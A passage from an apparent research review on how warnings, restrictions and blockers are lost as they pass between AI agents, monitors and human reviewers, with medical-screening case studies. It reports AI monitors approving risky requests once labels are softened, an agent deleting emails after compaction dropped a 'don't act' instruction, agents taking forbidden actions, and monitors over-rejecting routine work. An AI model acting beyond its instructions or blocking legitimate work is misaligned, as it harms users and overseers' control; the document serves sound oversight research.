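Nearly all the losses among summarisers came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B kept the label in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes. Testing a model as a summariser is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when it writes to memory.

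In the end-to-end test, a claim passed through a summariser and a memory compressor before it reached one of three monitors. The monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky requests when the label was intact, and 57% to 81% after the claim had passed through the chain.

But with the label in place, the monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of the routine requests, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected all of them. After the chain had removed or weakened the label, they rejected none. The label made these monitors more cautious about every request without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones. A company that fixed only its handoffs would avoid many bad approvals but also block much of its legitimate work, and staff might soon start overriding the monitor.

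Monitors may also approve risky requests when the summary keeps the flag's wording. When Hu switched to a better summariser, the share of cases in which the wording survived rose from 59% to 98%, but monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries tended to state the authorisation as the main point and move the doubt to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." Telling monitors to accept only verified authorisation solved the problem for two Qwen models, made a third more vulnerable, and led Llama to reject many properly verified requests. Replacing the label with an explicit warning reduced risky approvals to zero on all three models Hu tried, much as the stop status did for Sun and colleagues. Hu included no routine requests in that test, so we don't know how many of them the warning would have blocked.

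Most of the monitors were small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the two hosted models were inexpensive. Current frontier models may keep such labels more reliably and respond to them more selectively. The rates apply to the components tested, so a company would have to measure its own.

### Restrictions disappear before facts

Summaries lose some kinds of information more than others. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short workplace scenarios that combined facts the next agent needed with restrictions on what it could do with them, such as "for the coordinator only". Models summarised each scenario, and another model scored each fact and restriction from 0 (absent) to 1 (preserved).

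| Model | Restrictions, normal handoffs | Restrictions, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

With a limit of 25 words, the models completely dropped between 25% and 39% of the restrictions but none of the facts. The original scenarios averaged only 29 words, so the restrictions would nearly have fitted. A larger flagship model did no better under the same limit.

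This matters for flags because the useful part of a flag is often a restriction. A restriction such as "Don't send it yet" keeps the next agent from finishing its job, whereas a fact such as "The vendor summary is ready and the deadline is Friday" helps it. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the restrictions as instructions, models dropped them about as often, which suggests that mistaking them for background isn't the main reason. The cause is still unclear.

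The pattern also appears in real work. Long-running agents regularly replace their conversation history with a summary to free up space, a step called compaction. In recorded coding sessions with real users, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Scores on its benchmark tasks barely changed, so testing only the finished work would not reveal the loss. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a more serious case. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complied at first, but the summary produced by compaction left out that instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

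The wording of a restriction also affects whether the next agent obeys it. Wang and colleagues gave agents sensitive information with different warnings and counted how often it appeared in the final output. With no warning, GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 44 of 48 cases. It did so in 35 cases when told to "use discretion", 6 when asked to consider not disclosing the information, and 2 when told plainly that it was confidential. Counting paraphrases raises most of these numbers, but the large drop still comes between "use discretion" and the specific request. A reviewer's note that a finding is "worth keeping an eye on" would therefore probably have little more effect than no flag.

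### What the last reviewer can't see

A final review before anyone acts can make up for information lost between agents only if the reviewer can see more than the last handoff. Suppose a summariser turns both "approval is missing" and "approval was granted" into "approval has been addressed". No reviewer, however capable, could tell from that sentence alone which was true.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied the related problem of false figures that survive a chain of agents. A researcher agent extracted numbers from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer without access to the filings checked the report for consistency. In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from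 it and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, so the false number has a percentage and an explanation supporting it by the time the reviewer approves the analysis.

The researchers planted 346 such errors in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, working without the filings, caught 72.0% of them there and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with reference data caught 91.9% and then 67.1%. Access to the correct values still helped at the end, but less than at the beginning, because some figures by then appeared only in calculations and explanations. In the final report, 23.7% of the errors were missed by both methods.

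A deleted warning is at least as hard to spot, because it leaves no suspicious number behind and the report or plan reads as if nobody had objected.

Singh and Pawar recommend checking at each handoff. In a second experiment, 60.7% of the planted errors survived without any check and 58.4% with a check at the end, compared with 16.2% when a program checked every handoff. This comparison favors the handoff checks, because they also passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only detect errors. A final check that could send the report back would surely let fewer errors survive. The advice to check early is still sound, because the check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught only 76.9%. However, the reports were less internally consistent with the early checks, scoring an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the final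 one. In about a third of the cases caught, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence on the value of original records and also tested newer models. Agents played small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, eight agents each played a single life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. In another, one agent played all eight lives and remembered everything. After eight lives, the chain of agents had typically learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

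Liu then let each writer read the full record of all the earlier lives, but kept the notes at 300 characters. On the ten games where each model had lost most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for a weaker model. Most of the loss had come from summarising earlier summaries, and less from the length of the notes. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out or left open didn't help.

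Liu's explanation is that some observations make sense only in combination. A player sees a lamp blink just before the game ends, can't tell whether it matters, and leaves it out of the note. The next player sees another lamp blink and has nothing to connect it with. Weak warnings can get lost in the same way. If one agent notices an odd login, another notices an unusual file transfer, and each leaves its observation out because it seems insignificant, no later agent can connect the two. Keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary takes storage and some extra reading, but the handoff can stay short.

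An agent may still fail to use evidence that is available to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failures, so better storage would not have helped in these cases. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes two AI verifiers that accepted all 24 evidence files with planted defects, including some in which a summary was presented as raw output from a device. A simple program can catch defects like these if its designer has anticipated them, so it makes sense to leave such checks to code and use the model only for the rest.

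### One flag, written two ways

Suppose a reviewing agent finds that backups have been failing while another agent prepares to delete an old customer database. As free text, the handoff might read:

> Migration is on track and the old customer database is due for deletion this afternoon. The reviewer noted that the nightly backup has not completed since Tuesday, so it may be worth confirming this at some point.

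The facts are all there, but "may be worth confirming" turns a reason to stop into a suggestion. As a structured record, the same flag could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Blocked: do not delete the old customer database |
| Unmet condition | A complete backup that an engineer has successfully restored |
| Who can resolve it | The database engineer on call |
| Permitted alternative | Make the old database read-only and continue the migration |
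| Evidence | Backup logs from Wednesday to Friday |
| Verification | Reviewer read the logs; planner's claim that a second copy exists is unverified |

The last two rows add to the four fields from Sun and colleagues. They let a later reviewer return to the source, and they keep the doubt about the second copy next to the claim it concerns. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that a free-form summary doesn't show which statements are supported by system records, which rest on someone's memory, and where the two conflict.

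Free text does well for ordinary work. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which examined coding agents that take over unfinished tasks, found free-form notes competitive in several conditions, though structured notes were easier to inspect and reuse. Structure is more valuable for a blocker, because software can read a stop field and refuse the action without relying on a model to interpret it.

The format alone helps much less. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of handoff on 48 invented business tasks with mandatory requirements, using the small model Qwen3-8B. The results below are from runs without an attacker. In the "checked list" rows, software tested the final decision against each requirement, allowed one attempt to fix any failure, and refused to proceed if that failed.

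| Handoff | Correct decision | Requirement violated | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured data, unchecked | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Checked list, written by the model | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Checked list, written from the correct answers | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Putting the requirements into fields made little difference. Checking them prevented most of the violations, but only by stopping the pipeline, and the share of correct decisions didn't rise. The remaining violations disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list, so they came from requirements that the model had copied wrongly or missed. With two other models, violations were already rare with unchecked structured data, and the checked list did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues did not test whether that difference was more than chance.

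Wang and colleagues also found that the content of the fields matters more than their presence. When they attached to each fact an accurate list of the people allowed to see it, leaks fell to 0 of 48 on both main models. When they reversed the lists, agents leaked in 44 and 38 of 48 cases, about as often as with no restriction at all. With a fifth of the entries wrong, agents leaked nine times on each model. The accurate lists came from the researchers' own answers, so a real pipeline would still need a way to write them correctly.

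A summariser can damage a structured field as easily as a sentence. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept the "unverified" status in every case when it appeared in ordinary prose, but in only 10% of cases when it was a data field. Qwen2.5-7B kept it in 20% to 25% of the prose versions and more than 80% of the data fields. A safer design has ordinary software copy the record unchanged between stages and lets models write only the text around it.

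### How common the problem is

Sun and colleagues chose rewritings that put pressure on the blocker, so their rates don't indicate how often an ordinary handoff goes wrong. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in thinking mode took forbidden actions in 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini took none, although 22.7% of its handoffs were damaged. In a smaller set of runs, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened only 2.9% of its handoffs. The multihop handoffs came from a single model response that simulated several stages, so chains of separate agents could do better or worse.

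Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied handoff summaries that agents wrote for themselves. Two AI readers confirmed that 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's contained permissions that the record did not support. The readers saw only summaries that a set of rules had already picked out, so the true rates may be higher. The rates also don't count summaries that lose a blocker by leaving it out.

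Even 1.3% is a lot for a company whose agents write thousands of summaries a day, because a false approval affects what the next agent does. When Chu replaced the false approvals with neutral text and ran the next agent again, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

Nearly all of these experiments used invented tasks. Sun and colleagues also kept permissions fixed, so agents were always right to obey a blocker. In a real company, approval may arrive an hour after the reviewer writes the flag, and an agent that keeps refusing after that is also wrong. A handoff therefore has to preserve the condition for lifting a blocker as carefully as the blocker itself. None of these experiments tested whether agents stop obeying a blocker at the right time.

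## How reviewers accept or overrule a flag

A reviewer can wrongly reject a flag even when it reaches the right person on time with all its details. Better queues and handoffs don't prevent this, but designers can decide when the reviewer sees the flag and what a rejection requires. Both choices affect how many real findings are kept. The best evidence comes from breast screening.

### Ninety-three overruled cancers in UK breast screening

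In the study of stored mammograms described earlier, Warren and colleagues compared two sets of opinions on the same women. The human arm used the two original readers' opinions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the output of Google's mammography software. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it, deciding whether to recall each woman for more tests.

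Each pair saw the current images, any images from the previous screening round, and the first reader's notes. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas, but no confidence scores. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. The images were years old, so the decisions had no effect on anyone's care.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
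|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The first three rows give the share of cancers recalled. Interval cancers cause symptoms between screening rounds, and next-round cancers turn up at the following screening. The "before" columns show what would happen if a woman were recalled whenever at least one reader wanted to recall her.

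Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 473 of the 723 cancers, 70 more than the human arm. After arbitration, its total was 356, only nine more than the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Arbitration removed most of the early warning the AI had added, but it also prevented roughly 3,900 unnecessary recalls.

The pairs dropped 117 cancers in the AI arm. The AI had flagged 93 of these, and only the human first reader had flagged the other 24. For the 93, Warren and colleagues compared the AI's boxes with the true site of the cancer:

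| Where the AI had put its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer only | 24 |
| On the cancer and somewhere else | 20 |
| On one of several cancers | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |
| True site not recorded | 9 |

At most 48 of the 84 flags with a known site marked a cancer, and only half of those marked nothing else. If the 36 women with misplaced boxes had been recalled, further tests might have found some of their cancers, though only by chance.

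A reader could not always have used a box, even when it was in the right place. The experts who marked the true sites knew that the woman had developed cancer, and they often had the later images showing where. The pairs had neither advantage, and 8,148 of their 8,732 arbitrations in the two arms concerned women without cancer. The number of usable findings among the 93 is probably well below 48.

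False boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing. Women whose cancers were overruled had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without. Earlier images may also have influenced the readers. About 75% of the 93 women had images from a previous round, compared with about 50% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. A spot that hasn't changed in three years looks reassuring, and the readers may have known that the software didn't use earlier images. But they said the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of these cases, not much more than the 60% for all cases that had such images.

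The same pairs correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, so about 96% of their rejections were right. Whether they should have rejected fewer depends on how bad each mistake is. If *p* is the chance that a flag is correct, *H* the harm of missing a real problem and *C* the cost of a false alarm, it makes sense to act on the flag when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For the 2,400 rejected flags, *p* was 93 out of 2,400, or 3.9%. Recalling all of these women would have made sense only if missing a chance to catch a cancer early were at least 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Counting only the 48 flags in the right place raises the ratio to 49. Some people would accept either ratio. A better display could help readers tell stronger flags from weaker ones, so they wouldn't have to treat them all alike. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box,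 including earlier images in the AI's analysis, and telling readers later which of the AI's predictions were right.

### The safety net in German breast screening

In the UK study, the pairs saw the AI's boxes before they decided. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a system that shows its warning only after a reader's initial decision. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

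Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. Software scores the images beforehand, but the radiologists read them without seeing the score. If a radiologist calls a scan with a very high score normal, a feature the software's maker calls a safety net shows an alert marking the suspicious area. The radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. A radiologist who accepts it changes the assessment to suspicious, which sends the case to a conference of at least both readers and a head radiologist. The conference decides whether to recall the woman.

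The AI group contained 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the software:

| Stage | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net triggered | 3,959 | |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 | 38% |

"Triggered" means only that the score was above the threshold. No alert appears if the radiologist has already called the scan suspicious. By the study's definitions, this accounts for the 1,726 examinations in which the alert was triggered but not shown, so counting them as ignored flags would be a mistake.

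Flagged cancers could be lost at the next two stages. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the conferences decided against recalling another 536 women after a radiologist had accepted the alert. Nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer, because the study followed them for as little as 200 days. Of the accepted alerts, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. If rejected alerts were a quarter as likely to be correct, which is a guess, they would include about 55 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

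Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This may be a slight overstatement, since the other radiologist might have called some of the same scans suspicious. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always go on to cause harm. Rejecting some alerts may therefore have spared women unnecessary treatment.

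Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their ordinary one, which complicates the results. The worklist already showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because sharing markings with colleagues was easier there. For a time, the AI viewer also couldn't enlarge all four images together. As a result, the safety net was often absent for the scans most likely to need it. In the control group, where nobody used the AI viewer, 3,140 scans scored above the alert threshold without any radiologist seeing a warning.

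This habit also put more cancers in the control group, which would have made the AI look worse. The researchers corrected for it by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. After the correction, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 screened, compared with 5.7 and 38.3 without AI. The system seems to have found more cancers without adding false alarms. But it combined the alerts with "normal" tags, which may have discouraged unnecessary recalls, so the result can't be attributed to the safety net alone.

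### When the reviewer is right, and when a finding is lost

Frequent disagreement with an AI can mean that the AI is often wrong. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans. The tool, which US regulators had cleared, looks for nodules, small spots in the lung that are sometimes early cancers. The radiologists could see its output while writing their reports. The output and the report differed on at least one point in 546 scans. A senior radiologist reviewed those scans and agreed with the original report in all but two.

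This strongly supports letting radiologists overrule the tool, but it doesn't mean they correctly rejected 544 flags. In 206 of the scans, the differences concerned only minor nodules or details. In the other 340, they concerned a nodule that could affect the patient's care. Of those, 160 were about the nodule's type, size or location, and 180 were about whether a nodule was there. The paper doesn't separate nodules the AI wrongly flagged from those it missed. The senior radiologist also saw both the report and the AI's output, and the study used no later scans or biopsies, so a real nodule that both radiologists dismissed would count as a correct rejection.

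*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. It examined X-rays from a Budapest hospital before and after the hospital introduced fracture-detection software. In February 2024, when consulting the AI was optional, the X-rays showed 567 fractures. The AI found 57 that the radiologists' reports left out and missed 37 that the reports included. Radiologists found 90.0% of fractures, hardly more than the 89.0% their colleagues had found without AI three months earlier.

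The hospital kept no record of when radiologists used the AI, so in each of the 57 cases the radiologist may have looked at the AI's correct mark and disagreed, or never opened it. Disagreement calls for a better way of deciding whether to accept a flag, while unopened marks call for a better way of getting flags read. The English trial of chest X-ray software described earlier had a similar mismatch between software and reviewer in 53 lung cancers, which can delay diagnosis.

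The fractures were also less serious as a group than you would expect from their number. A patient can have several, and the radiologist reported none at all in only about 20 of the 405 patients with a fracture. When Gurabi and colleagues counted patients instead of fractures, the AI and the radiologists did about equally well.

### Whether reviewers discount a flag because it came from an AI

To test whether the source of an opinion matters, researchers have to show reviewers similar opinions under different labels. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first and marked findings with boxes. Four other radiologists then saw these boxes and could keep them, delete them or add their own.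 The researchers told them whether the boxes came from an AI or a person in only half the cases.

When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI, mainly because second readers were better at rejecting the AI's false alarms. Knowing who had read the case first also helped second readers, who corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't.

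The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. Most were small masses or faint asymmetries. Six of the dismissals happened when the source was hidden, so bias against the AI label can't explain them all. The AI's overall accuracy may matter more than its label. It raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and final decisions were correct in 80.8% of cases when it read first, compared with 85.0% when a person did. It was therefore reasonable on average to distrust the AI's boxes, though doing so was a mistake in those 13 cases.

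A larger set of results from ordinary screening suggests that doctors discount AI flags too much. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women. A panel of radiologists discussed the flagged cases and decided whom to recall:

| Who flagged the case | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
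|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The panels recalled women flagged by a single radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but found about half as many cancers per flagged case. For every 1,000 cases flagged by a single radiologist, they recalled 142 women and found about five cancers, compared with 46 women recalled and about 10 cancers found for every 1,000 cases flagged only by the AI.

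The panels may have correctly dismissed all but the few convincing AI flags, which would produce the same high share of cancers among the women recalled. These figures therefore do not prove that the panels rejected real cancers. The researchers planned to check by counting cancers that appeared later. Still, the panels gave great weight to agreement between two radiologists, although only one in 40 of the women they recalled on that basis had cancer.

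According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine specialists in a randomised study rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a human. Written advice can include reasons, while a box on an X-ray gives none, which may partly explain why doctors discount some kinds of AI opinion but not others.

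### When reviewers trust the AI too much

When reviewers ignore too many correct flags, telling them to trust the AI more helps only as long as the AI is reliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI gets worse and no one announces it, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

Researchers asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recordings of heartbeats and label each one normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but chose its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before they listened. The other half gave their own answer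 first and could change it after seeing the advice.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The answers the judge-first group gave before seeing the AI's advice stayed about equally accurate throughout, so neither fatigue nor harder recordings caused the drop. From the second block on, those unaided answers were more accurate than the participants' answers with the AI. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 42% of answers that were wrong all matched its advice.

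Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some apparently blamed themselves for the disagreements.

Answering before seeing the advice, which should help people resist bad advice, showed no benefit. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With only 24 people in each group, the exact gap is uncertain. The last block also paired each recording with the wrong visual display, as a further sign of malfunction, which may have confused people in ways a real fault would not.

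HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research on diagnosing skin conditions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. People relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, and users often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the same research by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians. It adds that the persuasive effect was much weaker, though still present, in people with clinical training.

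These results are compatible with the heartbeat study. Judging first may prevent an explanation from shaping a reviewer's first impression, but the reviewer can still abandon a correct answer when the AI's answer is different. The AI in the heartbeat study gave an answer for every recording, whereas the German safety net showed an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations. Radiologists there rejected about half of the alerts, so they weren't accepting them automatically.

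The same reviewers can reject correct flags and accept false ones. The second readers in the study by Sossavi and colleagues rejected 13 of 316 correct flags (4%) and accepted 201 of 394 false alarms (51%). Although over half the women in that study had no cancer, cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening, which may have made the readers cautious about rejecting a flag. Telling them to trust flags more would probably have reduced the 13 wrong rejections but increased the 201 wrong acceptances. To know whether its reviewers are improving, a team needs to measure both error rates, because either one can fall just because reviewers accept or reject more flags overall.

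### What it should take to reject a flag

A pipeline can leave each rejection to one reviewer's judgement, or it can add a safeguard. Four common safeguards have very different costs:

| Rule | Cost in false alarms | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either reader objects | About 3,900 more unnecessary recalls in the UK study | No arbitration, but many more follow-up tests |
| Read the item before seeing the flag | No increase in recalls in PRAIM | A full reading of every item |
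| Get a second opinion before rejecting a severe flag | Some false alarms come back | Small if few flags qualify |
| Write down the reason for rejecting | Some, if reviewers accept flags to avoid writing | Perhaps half a minute per rejection |

Only the rule of acting whenever either reader flags a case guarantees that no reviewer can overrule a correct flag. In the UK study's AI arm, this rule would have kept the 117 cancers that arbitration dropped, but with about 33 unnecessary recalls for each. This estimate is optimistic, because many of the AI's boxes were in the wrong place and further tests might not have found the cancer.

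The same rule would have worked very well on the Budapest X-rays. The published totals imply that the AI found every fracture the radiologists missed in February. Acting whenever either reported a fracture would have added 57 fractures and only 31 false alarms. Fractures made up about half of the cases in that study, whereas fewer than 2% of the women in the UK study had or developed cancer. The rule therefore suits problems that are common or easy to check. For rare problems, a designer can limit it to the strongest flags. Warren and colleagues mention sending women straight to recall when the AI's confidence is very high, so that arbitrators would no longer decide those cases.

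Reading a scan before seeing the AI verdict adds little work in breast screening because radiologists read every scan anyway. The median reading time was 30 seconds for scans with no AI verdict and 99 seconds for the few that triggered the safety net. In a pipeline where reviewers see only flagged items, reading everything would defeat the purpose of the screen. Reviewers there can still do a partial version by opening the flagged code or conversation and recording a first impression before seeing what problem the screening model reported. This is a weaker test than the one in Germany because the reviewer still knows that the item was flagged.

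A second opinion adds little work if it applies only to a small group of flags. For example, another radiologist could have rechecked all 1,156 rejected alerts in PRAIM. At 99 seconds each, that would have taken about 32 hours, spread over 12 sites and more than a year and a half. Second opinions take much more time when they are applied widely. The AI arm in the UK needed 5,283 arbitrations, compared with 3,449 in the human arm. The AI still saved an estimated 40% of reading time overall because it replaced half of the ordinary readings.

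Adding a second person also doesn't guarantee a better answer, since both members of a UK pair had agreed to overrule the flag on each of the 93 cancers. Another reviewer who sees the same images and knows the verdict may well repeat the mistake. It makes more sense to give that reviewer a different task, which is how the lcms2 flaw described earlier survived a unanimous rejection. A second radiologist could similarly examine the marked area without knowing the first verdict and look for the best case for recalling the woman.

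None of these studies tested written reasons. Gurabi and colleagues suggest that future trials require radiologists to acknowledge or respond to the AI's findings, which would at least distinguish rejected flags from unread ones. A good reason is one that somebody else can check. "Unchanged since the 2023 image" tells a later reader which image to look at, while "not suspicious" only repeats the verdict. A checkable reason is just as useful when a manager at an AI company decides that a flagged chat user poses no danger.

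At 30 seconds each, explaining the 2,400 rejected flags in the UK study would have taken 20 hours. Reviewers at the invented company with no filter reject over 1,400 flags a day, so they would spend about 12 hours a day in total writing reasons. The company could offer them a short list of standard reasons for ordinary flags and require a full sentence only for severe ones.

Requiring a written reason only for rejections can also push reviewers towards accepting flags, because accepting takes less effort. Doctors may already feel legal pressure to accept them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI. A doctor who fears this may order a scan that the patient doesn't need. A recorded reason could help in court by showing that the doctor considered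 the flag carefully, but it also documents the disagreement. Asking for a short reason for either decision would at least remove the difference in effort.

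## When a final output replaces a preliminary one

Findings can also get lost when a final output replaces a preliminary one. The final output may leave out a correct early warning, or it may find a problem that an early all-clear missed, but only after people have acted on the all-clear. Staff may also withdraw a false warning while other people keep acting on it. That correction can get lost for much the same reasons as a true finding, though a withdrawn false warning is not strictly a lost flag.

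### Early warnings that the final output leaves out

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department after a fall. The hospital sends her head scan to a radiologist and also to an AI tool that looks for bleeding, and on this invented morning the tool is slow:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:48 | The scanner sends the images to the radiologist and the AI tool |
| 10:02 | The radiologist opens the scan, with no AI result yet |
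| 10:06 | The radiologist signs a report of "no bleeding", and the scan leaves the worklist |
| 10:09 | The AI tool flags a possible small bleed, and the software files the flag with the scan |
| 10:20 | The emergency doctor reads the signed report and sends the woman home |

The radiologist missed a faint bleed, and the tool, which is there to catch such mistakes, flagged it after the report was signed. But signing the report had taken the scan off the worklist, and no rule puts it back when a new result arrives. Anyone who checks the record later will find a flag and a normal report, and may assume that the radiologist overruled the flag, since only the timestamps show that the report was signed first.

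A flag that arrives before the report can also be lost. If the emergency doctor had seen the flag at 10:01 and the final report didn't mention it, the doctor would probably trust the report without knowing whether the radiologist had opened the flag.

Teams of AI agents have the same weakness, because one model usually writes a final answer that replaces everything the others said. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured what goes wrong at this step. It tested six architectures, which are designs for how models acting as medical specialists discuss a case and combine their opinions, on three text and three image medical datasets. It used four language-model settings for each type of dataset, which made 144 combinations and 14,400 cases. Another model audited the discussions without influencing them.

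| Failure in the combined answer | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Follows an agent because of its role, without checking the evidence | 28.76% |
| Leaves contradictory arguments unresolved | 5.48% |
| Drops a correct minority view | 5.11% |

In one case, an agent correctly identified enlarged fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain, but two others classified them as normal, and the final answer followed the majority. In another, three agents chose the same answer but used incompatible cancer staging rules, and the model that combined their outputs labeled the conflict a difference in terminology.

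All three figures are shares of the cases that the auditor checked for that failure, and each case counts once, however many rounds of discussion it had. The cases behind the 5.11% presumably include many in which the agents agreed or the minority was wrong. When a correct minority faced a wrong majority, the chance of losing its view must therefore have been higher than 5.11%, but we can't tell from this rate how much higher.

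The researchers also report how often each problem occurred as a share of the checks at each step. The auditor found a suppressed minority in about 4% of first-round checks, but in 17% to 19% of checks in the second and third rounds. Deference to a role rose from 35% at the first synthesis, where a model combines the opinions, to 69% at the third. Neglected contradictions rose from 3% to 70%. Some of this increase probably reflects which cases were left, since a team that agrees quickly doesn't need a third round.

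The auditor also makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 400 of its verdicts, 20 positive and 20 negative for each of ten types of failure. They disagreed with 48 of the 200 positive verdicts and 6 of the 200 negative ones. Zhu and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 96.5% and specificity of 80.8%, but that sensitivity applies to a sample in which half the verdicts were positive. For a rare failure, nearly all verdicts are negative, so even a 3% error rate among them can mean the auditor misses a large share of the failures. If the pooled error rates held for suppressed minority views, the auditor would have correctly identified the failure in about 3.9% of cases and missed it in another 2.8%. The true rate would then be nearer 7%, and the auditor would catch fewer than 60% of these failures. Only 40 verdicts were checked for each type, so the true rate could also be well below 5.11%.

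These were benchmark questions with known answers, and no doctor took part in the discussions, so the rates don't carry over directly to a hospital. The loss would be hard for a doctor to notice, though, because a confident final answer doesn't show that one agent objected. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing how the agents voted, why any of them dissented, and any unresolved contradictions.

### Final outputs that arrive after people have acted

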